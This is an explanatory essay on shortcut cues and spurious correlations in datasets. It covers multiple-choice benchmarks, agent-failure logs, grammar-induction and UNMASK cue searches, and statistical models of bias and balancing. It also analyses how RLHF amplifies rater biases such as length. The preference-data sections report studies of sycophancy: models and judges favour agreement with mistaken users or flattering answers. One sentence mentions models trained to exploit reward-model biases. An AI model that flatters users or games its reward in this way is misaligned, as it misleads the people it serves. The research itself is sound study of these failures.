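Students who half remember a subject do better than chance on multiple-choice tests by ruling out absurd options and considering what the examiner probably had in mind. People don't usually take this to mean that the test is broken. Language models might use the same strategies.

The 2024 experiments tested three explanations. Memorisation seemed unlikely, because the models did no better than the baseline when the researchers kept the question but deleted the options or made them all identical. A bias towards particular options explained part of the success, but on ARC and MMLU the models did worse when they judged each option alone, so they must also have compared the options. Finally, the models could sometimes reconstruct the question. Among the answerable questions that Llama 2 wrote to fit the options and then answered correctly, 42% (18 of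 43) matched the original in meaning.

In 2025 the researchers read 180 written chains of reasoning from three models. Some of the reasoning was plainly shallow, as when one model preferred 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question for an ARC item, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it got the item right and 9% of the time if it got the item wrong.

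This is suggestive rather than conclusive. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, although these texts passed three standard consistency checks. The researchers also can't rule out that some of the questions were in the training data, which would make them easy to "guess".

A science test is meant to measure knowledge such as the fact that spiders don't eat grass, so a model that uses this fact to rule out an option is showing relevant knowledge. Picking the odd one out, however, depends on how the examiner assembled the list. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the glass bottle.

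The odd one out is good evidence about the answer as long as examiners keep writing lists of options that way, but it doesn't help when someone asks the model a question without giving options. A high options-only score therefore shows a fault in the benchmark if people use the benchmark to measure how well a model answers questions, even if the model reasoned cleverly to get that score. It is weak evidence of a fault in the model. Balepur and colleagues recommend publishing options-only scores next to the ordinary ones, which would at least let readers see how much the scores depend on the questions.

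### Pictures and agent logs

Questions about pictures can also reveal their answers. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model can answer many of the questions in VQA, a standard collection of such questions, without seeing the image. Some answers are general knowledge, such as the colour of a banana. Others can probably be guessed because people tend to ask about what they see, so a question about a dog suggests that the photograph contains one. Gururangan and colleagues mention the reverse case, in which systems meant to find the object described by a phrase did well without reading the phrase.

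People who label examples also leave cues, even if they write nothing. Some recent benchmarks contain records of an AI agent's failed attempts at tasks, such as changing an airline booking, and a model must identify the step that caused each failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that in τ-bench, a test of such agents, replaying the attempt can confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures, and the rest are labeled by convention. Where confirmed steps are rare, the labeled step is nearly always the point at which the agent gave up, so always picking the last step is nearly always right, without any need to read the log. On failures with a confirmed step, the best position-based rule does little better than chance.

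*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether the models that judge these logs follow such cues, which the presence of the cues alone doesn't show. The test moves one cue within a log and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the answer must come from the cue.

### Searching for cues automatically

Every test so far needed someone to suspect a particular word or part of the input. A computer can check every word against the label, but that would miss cues that involve both sentences, such as "the hypothesis replaces *man* with *woman*".

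In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) searched for such patterns with a program that learns a grammar from a dataset's sentences, without using their labels. When each example is a pair of sentences, the grammar describes both together, as a series of words that the second sentence keeps, replaces, adds or drops. The program then uses the grammar to split each example into pieces and ranks the pieces by their mutual information with the label.

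In a sample of SNLI, 1,235 examples replaced the subject with an opposite, such as *man* with *woman*, and 91% of them were contradictions. Of the examples that added an adjective, 72% were neutral. In a set of film reviews, some texts included ratings such as "10/10", and reviews that mentioned any of a group of names, including Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll, were negative 95.5% of the time. In a dataset meant to distinguish subjective sentences from objective ones, 86% of sentences with "the film" or similar phrases were subjective, and 80% of those with "his wife" or similar phrases were objective, because the subjective sentences came from reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries.

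The program doesn't distinguish spurious patterns from valid ones. If one sentence describes a woman standing and the other describes her sitting, they contradict each other, and the task requires comparing them. The pattern becomes a shortcut only when a model applies it regardless of the rest of the text, for example to a caption that mentions two women. The method also can't handle long sentence pairs, which excluded about 20% of SNLI.

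*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns that predict labels and tests whether a trained classifier uses them. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that can check any example for the pattern. The program keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. For the test, it has a language model edit a pattern out of an example without changing the meaning, and has a second language model check the edit. It then measures whether the classifier becomes less confident in the label that the pattern predicts.

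On MultiNLI, UNMASK rediscovered two well-known cues, negation and the number of words the two sentences share. It tested ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same data. RoBERTa's predictions didn't depend on the cues for contradiction that affected BERT.

The exact counts may be off because UNMASK usually removes all the patterns in an example together, so it can attribute one pattern's effect to another. It can also find only patterns that a language model proposes. But it doesn't flag every pattern it tests. For classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, it found patterns that predicted the label but none that the classifiers relied on, and retraining the classifiers to ignore those patterns didn't help.

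## Cues in human preference judgments

The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses left cues in their wording. People also help train language models by reading two answers and choosing the better one, and their choices can introduce cues too. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, length predicts which answer is labeled "preferred".

Developers collect such comparisons because recognising a helpful answer is easier than defining one. A typical record contains a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the raters' role varies. For HH-RLHF, a collection from Anthropic, crowd workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on an open website.

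### From comparisons to scores

Raters can only compare answers that already exist. To score new ones, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number r. They usually link the scores to the choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

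Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, whatever the extra words are. Any other surface feature that sways raters affects the scores in the same way.

### How training amplifies a price

Developers next train the language model to write answers that score highly, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). To keep the text from degenerating, they subtract a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the known solution to this trade-off in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

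new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r / λ)

If a long and a short answer are otherwise equal, training multiplies the odds of the long answer by e^(0.41 / λ), which is 1.5^(1/λ). The figures in the table are for an original model that wrote long answers half the time.

| Penalty weight λ | Odds multiplied by | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
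| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.04 | about 25,000 | over 99.99% |

With λ = 1, the language model would write long answers exactly as often as raters choose them. In practice the penalty is often much weaker. In *A Long Way to Go*, a detailed study of length, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that λ = 0.04 worked best. A length bonus of 0.41 reflects only a slight preference among raters, but the model gets the highest score by collecting it on every answer. Generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has a similar effect. If eight candidates are otherwise equal and each has a 50% chance of being long, at least one will be long 99.6% of the time, and a long one will be chosen.

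Real training stops well short of this optimum, and answers differ in other ways that affect their scores. The original model must also vary, because multiplying the odds does nothing to a feature that it never produces. The formula therefore shows which way training pushes and how hard it could push, but it doesn't forecast the result. (Researchers have also trained language models to exploit biases that they invented for the purpose, which a later section covers.)

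### Length at each stage of training

Singhal and colleagues tracked length through the whole process on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and uses upvotes instead of raters' judgments. For RLCD, a program produced better and worse replies by giving a language model different instructions. Lengths below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

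| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Of the three datasets, WebGPT's raters had the weakest tendency to choose longer answers, but its reward model had the strongest correlation with length. The model agreed with only 61.5% of the raters' choices, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On all three datasets, the reward models were unsure about most comparisons. Most of their confident predictions favored the longer answer, including most of those that were wrong.

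The last row comes from comparing answers of similar length before and after training. The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate because few answers after training were as short as those before it. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting answers were preferred to the original model's answers in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% after ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the answers from the model trained for length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged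 repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

They then discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but left it at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on the balanced data was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On Stack, however, training against the balanced reward model produced shorter answers that beat those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. Balancing seems to help only if the comparisons contain something besides length that the reward model can learn.

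### When a cue is also a merit

Raters may be right to prefer a longer answer, because it may explain more. The example with the length bonus of 0.41 assumed equally good answers, but in real data nobody knows which pairs are equally good. Suppose the longer answer is more complete in half of all pairs and wins 70% of those, while in the other half it wins 50%. It then wins 60% overall, and its entire advantage comes from being more complete. A reward model that can't recognise completeness would still give longer answers a higher reward.

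Answer length predicts quality much as a lake predicts a duck in a photograph. The lake cue fails when a photographer happens to come across a duck on dry land, but RLHF causes the distribution shift itself, because it actively searches for answers that score highly. If padding is easier to produce than explanation, training will produce padding, and length will stop predicting quality.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two parts by statistical control in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. "Sycophancy" here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. The researchers then fitted

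P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

where φᵢ is +1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if there is no difference. Each αᵢ is the price of one feature with the others held fixed. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion adjustable numbers. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

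Like matching patients, the regression controls only for what someone has recorded, so its estimate of the effect of agreement includes any unrecorded merit that answers agreeing with the user tend to have. The estimate also depends on GPT-4's judgements. The effects of overlapping features are hard to estimate separately, so Sharma and colleagues reported explicit and implicit agreement as one feature.

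### Editing one feature at a time

Another approach is to edit an answer so that only the suspect feature changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They then compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

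Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The reward models disagreed with it on over 50% of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for lists. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, so the high rate alone is not evidence of a serious bias. For sycophancy, people and reward models both chose the flattering version about half the time, while the commercial judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

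Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time (log-odds of 0.64). When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time (log-odds of 0.18). But people liked jargon less in the edited pairs than in the training data. Answers with jargon may have done better in the training data partly because they tended to be more expert. Editing may also have made the jargon more conspicuous, and so more annoying, than usual.

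### Comparing answers with the truth

When a question has a right answer, researchers can test a reward model against correctness instead of people's preferences. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a wordy right answer. Wordiness should not affect how often the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. An older reward model did better when the right answer was wordy, but several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the old preference for length.

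To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model gave the right answer its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the four newer ones in 24% to 58%. The selection had removed most cases in which a model could not identify the answer, where deferring to the user can be reasonable. The reward models also penalised hedging, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

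Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt in which a user was mistaken. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated more candidates and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the reward model used for Claude 2. Keeping the highest-scoring answer reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. A reward model that favors both truth and agreement can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompt.

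These experiments test reward models, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices to see whether the agreement in them was appropriate. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. On a separate check of whether agreement was appropriate, the model matched human labels about 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

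| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable answer won | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| More agreeable answer lost | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters have only a weak preference for agreement, often where agreement is appropriate, and that this undermines the simple account that human feedback teaches flattery. The table supports the claim that agreement is often appropriate for HH-RLHF, but not for Chatbot Arena. In both datasets, when the two answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% in the example about length, and even a preference of that size can have a large effect in training. The researchers acknowledge that even appropriate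 agreement can cause trouble, because a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general.

Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries, shows that raters don't always strongly prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more because they hold any misconception the prompt contains. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many ways to test it. Checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't necessarily expose such a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about biases caused by shared working conditions, which affect many raters in the same direction.

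### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models as judges in place of human raters, which changes the cues but doesn't remove them. Soumik (2026) tested five of these judges in *Judging the Judges*. Their style bias, usually a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while their bias towards an answer's position was at most 0.04. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds of bias and found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still highly susceptible to several.

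Written principles don't reliably solve the problem either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model scored answers on named behaviours, so the researchers could forbid a positive weight for sycophancy. The resulting penalty made the scores less sensitive to users' opinions.

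### Removing the unearned part

Most reward models don't have such labels, and removing a bias from them is harder. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training comparisons in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mainly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had not been choosing answers with either of these features more often than people did, so the extra comparisons overcorrected.

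Suppressing one feature can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the comparisons themselves, because many different reward functions fit the same set of choices. A spurious feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one, and collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. To tell the two apart, a developer has to train a language model against the repaired reward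 and measure several features of its output. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published repairs, and none included enough evidence of this kind to establish success.

Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in which reward models' internal features shift when an answer becomes wordier or more hesitant, then removed the component along that direction. This reduced the length and hedging biases with little effect on overall accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy, because the features for agreeing with a mistaken user overlapped with those for agreeing with a correct one, and the edit could not reduce the first without reducing the second or doing other damage.

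## Why almost every feature correlates with the label

In a dataset of ordinary size, almost every feature correlates with the label at least slightly, including features with no unusual history like those of lakes, hospital markers, chest drains, negations and long answers. Some of these correlations arise by chance, some from how people choose the examples, and some because things in the examples normally occur together.

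### Correlation by luck

If someone labels 100 photographs by flipping a coin, no feature has anything to do with the label, but the coin will probably come up heads at slightly different rates for dark and bright pictures. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between an irrelevant feature and the label is typically around 1/√n in size, where n is the number of examples, which is 0.1 for 100 examples.

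This is small for one feature, but a learner can choose among a great many. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, even before anyone considers shapes or objects. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, worked out how strong the best of many lucky correlations is likely to be. For p unrelated, irrelevant features and a large n, it is approximately

largest correlation ≈ max(|Z₁|, …, |Zₚ|) / √n

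where each Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The largest of 10,000 such draws is usually close to 4 in size, so with 100 examples the best of 10,000 irrelevant features correlates with the label at about 0.4. (The exact distribution for normally distributed data, which *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) quotes, gives 0.39.) More features raise the figure slowly. A million features and 100 examples would give just under 0.5.

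A combination of features can fit the label by chance much better than a single feature can. Fan, Shao and Zhou used 47,292 measurements of gene activity from each of 90 people to predict the activity of one more gene. A standard method selected 25 of the measurements, and predictions based on them had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. The fair comparison is with the best correlation that 25 measurements chosen from 47,292 irrelevant ones could achieve, which can also be very high.

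More examples weaken these correlations. Among 10,000 irrelevant features, the strongest correlation with the label is about 0.04 in a dataset of 10,000 examples and 0.004 in a dataset of a million. An i.i.d. test set also reveals them, because the coincidences in the old examples don't recur in new ones. In large datasets, chance correlations matter mainly for rare features. If a word has nothing to do with SNLI's three labels and occurs in only three examples, the probability that all three have the same label is one in nine.

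### Biased selection

A correlation that comes from how people choose examples does not shrink as the dataset grows. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple model of a biased collector.

Imagine a source of film reviews in which "amazing" appears equally often in positive and negative ones, the negative ones being sarcastic or saying that the film was not amazing. Whenever the collector comes across a negative review with the word, she discards it with probability r and draws another. Out of 1,000 reviews with the word, she keeps all 500 positive ones. If r is 0.1, she also keeps 450 of the 500 negative ones, so 500 of the remaining 950 are positive, or 52.6%. In general,

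P(positive | "amazing") = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 1/2 with no bias and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. In Gardner and colleagues' model, the discarding represents anything that makes one pairing rarer in the collection than it should be, such as instructions that prompt writers to use certain words. Hardly anyone actually discards examples this way.

The number of examples does not appear in the formula. If n is the number of times the word occurs, more data only brings the observed share closer to 1/(2 − r). The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, and substituting p = 1/(2 − r) gives

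variance = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² n)

The paper prints this with an extra square, as ((1 − r)/(2 − r)²)² / n, which can't be right. With no bias it would give 1/(16n), when the variance for a fair coin is 1/(4n). The slip doesn't affect the paper's results, because the test for bias uses the correct formula:

z = (observed share − ½) / √(¼ / n)

A large z means that luck is an unlikely explanation. With 28,000 words to test, some would look biased by luck alone, so Gardner and colleagues divided the usual significance level of 0.01 by 28,000. A word then fails the test if z is above about 4.96. Putting 1/(2 − r) in place of the observed share and solving for n shows how often a word must occur before its expected share reaches this threshold:

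n = (4.96 × (2 − r) / r)²

| Probability of discarding, r | Share of positive reviews | Occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 970,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | about 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | about 220 |

With that many occurrences, the test detects the bias about half the time, since the observed share may fall above or below the expected share.

Even a slight bias therefore becomes detectable in a large enough dataset. More data strengthens the evidence for the bias without making the bias larger, so Gardner and colleagues' description of large datasets as deviating more and more from balance is a little misleading. A word that appears with one label 50.3% of the time is nearly useless to a classifier by itself, however certain the bias is, though a classifier can combine many such words.

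Adding writers can reduce a dataset's bias even when adding examples from the same writers would not. If one writer tends to leave out negative reviews containing "amazing" and another tends to leave out positive reviews containing it, their biases partly cancel. Biases that writers share because they read the same instructions or speak the same language don't cancel.

### Testing every word in SNLI

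Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs whose writers left many cues to the labels. SNLI has three labels, so a word that doesn't correlate with the label would appear with each one a third of the time. A very large number of words deviated from this enough to fail the test.

Some were the familiar extreme cases, such as "nobody". But the two words with the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label were "for" and "to", and "there" and "near" were among the top five for entailment. "For" and "to" often introduce the added purposes that are typical of neutral hypotheses. The labels for these words are only slightly unbalanced, but the words are so common that luck can't explain it. Earlier searches had looked for words that nearly always appear with one label, and so had missed them. (Gardner and colleagues counted every use of a word separately,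 which overstates the evidence a little when a word appears twice in one pair.)

They also tested a grammar task, in which a program must decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun. People eat spaghetti "with forks", which describes the eating, or "with meatballs", which describes the spaghetti. Many combinations of a verb and a preposition came close to the threshold or passed it. Some of these correlations reflect English itself. For example, a phrase with "of" almost never belongs to the verb "have", so an unbiased sample of English would show the same correlation.

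To find out whether slight correlations affect models, Gardner and colleagues gave trained classifiers only one word at a time as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it with the 50 with the weakest. A classifier trained on SNLI gave the label a higher average probability when it saw the strongly linked words. The difference was 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the smaller dataset, but they also used a different model for RTE.

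This experiment shows which label the classifier tends to predict when the input contains almost no evidence, but not how much one word affects the prediction for a full pair of sentences, where other evidence can outweigh it.

### Correlations that nobody selected

Biased selection isn't necessary either. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrated this with a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. A simplified version, with one phrase of each kind, writes a sentence as follows:

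1. Choose the food and the opinion together. Praise for pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4. Criticism of pizza and praise for sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4.
2. To praise the food, write "was delicious" with probability β₊, and otherwise "wasn't disappointing".
3. To criticise it, write "was disappointing" with probability β₋, and otherwise "wasn't delicious".

Half of the sentences are praise, whatever the settings. The chance that a sentence is praise, given one of its words, is

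P(praise | "pizza") = (1 + α) / 2

P(praise | "was") = β₊ / (β₊ + β₋)

P(praise | "delicious") = β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋)

All three equal 1/2 only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2. Pizza and sushi must be equally popular, and people must phrase exactly half of their praise and half of their criticism as a negation. The table shows what happens with more natural habits.

| Writers' habits | "pizza" | "was" | "delicious" |
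|---|---|---|---|
| Exact balance (α = 0, β₊ = β₋ = 0.5) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Negation is rare (α = 0, β₊ = β₋ = 0.9) | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Critics negate more often (α = 0, β₊ = 0.9, β₋ = 0.7) | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| The same, and pizza is more popular (α = 0.2) | 60% | 56% | 75% |

In the second row, both foods are equally popular and both opinions equally common. "Delicious" still predicts praise 90% of the time because people seldom write "wasn't delicious". The collector in the earlier model would produce the same 90% if she discarded 89% of the critical reviews containing the word, but here nobody discarded any reviews. Gardner and colleagues count ordinary word frequencies as a form of bias. Eisenstein objects that habits like these aren't bias under any reasonable definition.

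Each additional construction in the grammar adds another condition that must hold exactly, so Eisenstein concludes that complete balance would be extremely rare in real language. The same is true of pictures. A lake in the background helps predict whether a bird is a waterbird unless exactly the same share of waterbirds and landbirds appear on water, and there is no reason why those shares should be equal.

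### Which of these correlations are spurious

If nearly every feature correlates with the label, researchers have to decide which correlations are a problem.

Gardner and colleagues give the broadest answer. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which every label should be equally likely given any single feature, and argue that understanding language is one. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so she works out the opinion from how the words fit together. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They accept that such a correlation is useful for merely sorting film reviews, but object to it when the aim is to build a machine that understands how people express opinions, or to test whether a machine does.

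Eisenstein would treat "pizza" and "delicious" differently. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion in any sentence, so the opinion is *counterfactually invariant* to the food. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the opinion every time. He considers a correlation most worth removing when the label is invariant to the feature, as it is for "pizza" in the last row of the table. This fits the idea of a spurious feature as one irrelevant to the task.

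The two criteria can disagree in both directions. In the last row, "pizza" predicts praise even though changing it would not affect the opinion. In the first row, "delicious" predicts nothing by itself, but changing it always reverses the opinion. We therefore can't tell from correlations alone which words matter to the meaning.

Eisenstein also expects correlations like the one with "pizza" to be less reliable. Reviewers who dislike pizza are easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. This is a good reason to worry more about "pizza", but the correlation with "delicious" isn't fully stable either. It falls from 90% to 75% between the second and third rows because critics start to negate more often, even though the word's meaning stays the same. Gardner and colleagues are right that a model relying on "delicious" alone could fail in a new setting.

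#### Testing for invariance

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) used the same idea to formalise tests in which researchers alter an input and see whether the prediction changes. If X(z) is the input as it would have been with some property set to z, a model f passes when

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts a diagnosis from doctors' notes collected at several hospitals. The prediction should not change if a note were rewritten in another hospital's style and the patient's condition stayed the same.

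A model is invariant to the hospital if its predictions would stay the same had a patient's notes been written at a different one. Nobody can observe both versions of the notes, but researchers can check some consequences of invariance in ordinary data. The condition and the hospital both influence the notes, so an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the hospital among patients with the same condition. When the text determines the label, as when a moderator judges a post, the predictions must be independent of the irrelevant property overall.

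Using the wrong check can penalise a good model. In the earlier example with disease rates of 30% and 2%, a perfect detector would predict the disease 15 times as often at hospital A as at hospital B. It would fail the overall check but pass the one among patients with the same condition. Even passing the right check doesn't prove that a model is invariant.

#### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

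Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, keep the word "spurious" for both kinds of feature but argue that models should treat them differently. They use two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if someone changed the feature, in an example that has both.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither.

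A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for the label, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" in a contradiction is often necessary, because removing it may remove the contradiction, but it isn't sufficient. A model therefore has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

Joshi and colleagues compared an irrelevant feature with a necessary one in MultiNLI. For the irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, chosen so that 90% of them were neutral. The necessary feature, word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, was already in the data. When a hypothesis repeats most of the premise's words, the premise often implies it, but changing one of those words often changes the label.

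The researchers balanced the labels for each feature, trained a network on one group of examples and tested it on the other. A network trained only on marked examples did about as well on unmarked ones, and vice versa. But a network trained on pairs with many shared words did poorly on pairs with few, especially on entailments, even though word overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. Classifying a pair with many shared words may require only knowing that "entire" can mean "whole", while classifying a pair with few may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

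Joshi and colleagues also removed each feature from the network's internal representation. Accuracy changed little when they removed the exclamation marks but fell substantially when they removed word overlap. Both experiments support the distinction, but they compare an artificial mark with a complicated natural property, so necessity may not be the only difference that matters.

Necessary features are also hard to test. Changing one can change the correct answer, so researchers instead look for examples that have the feature but a different label. The test set HANS, for example, contains pairs with complete word overlap in which the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. The network RoBERTa got 56.2% of these right, compared with 93.6% of similar high-overlap pairs from MultiNLI. Many HANS pairs depend on grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so a low score may also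 reflect unfamiliar grammar, not just reliance on overlap.

### The limits of balancing

Anyone who accepts the broad definition will want to balance every word across the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use a dataset of four phrases to show why that isn't enough:

| Phrase | Opinion |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
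| not bad | positive |

Each word appears once with each opinion, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive and "not good" is negative without learning that "not" reverses the meaning. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

Balancing the two-word phrases as well would require adding examples such as a negative one with "very good" and a positive one with "not good". Then neither the phrases nor the words would predict the label. If a dataset is balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, each complete text is equally likely to have any label, so a model can't learn to predict the label from the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the rest. Their extreme case doesn't rule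 this out, since the four phrases are balanced for single words and a model could still learn the right rule from them.

#### Reweighting thousands of words

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried partial balancing on real data. They weighted each training example so that every common word would be as balanced as possible across the labels. For SNLI, this meant balancing 3,866 words at once.

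Some words rarely appear outside one label. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other examples. Balancing that word alone would require giving each of those 13 about 364 times the weight of each contradiction.

The table shows the average gap between a word's labels and an even split, before and after reweighting. It also shows the same gap for 200 randomly chosen two-word phrases, which the researchers had not tried to balance. QNLI pairs questions with sentences, and QQP pairs questions that may be duplicates.

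| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Single words became more balanced, but phrases became less balanced. On MultiNLI, even single words became less balanced, with their gap rising from 0.022 to 0.084, perhaps because it was so small initially.

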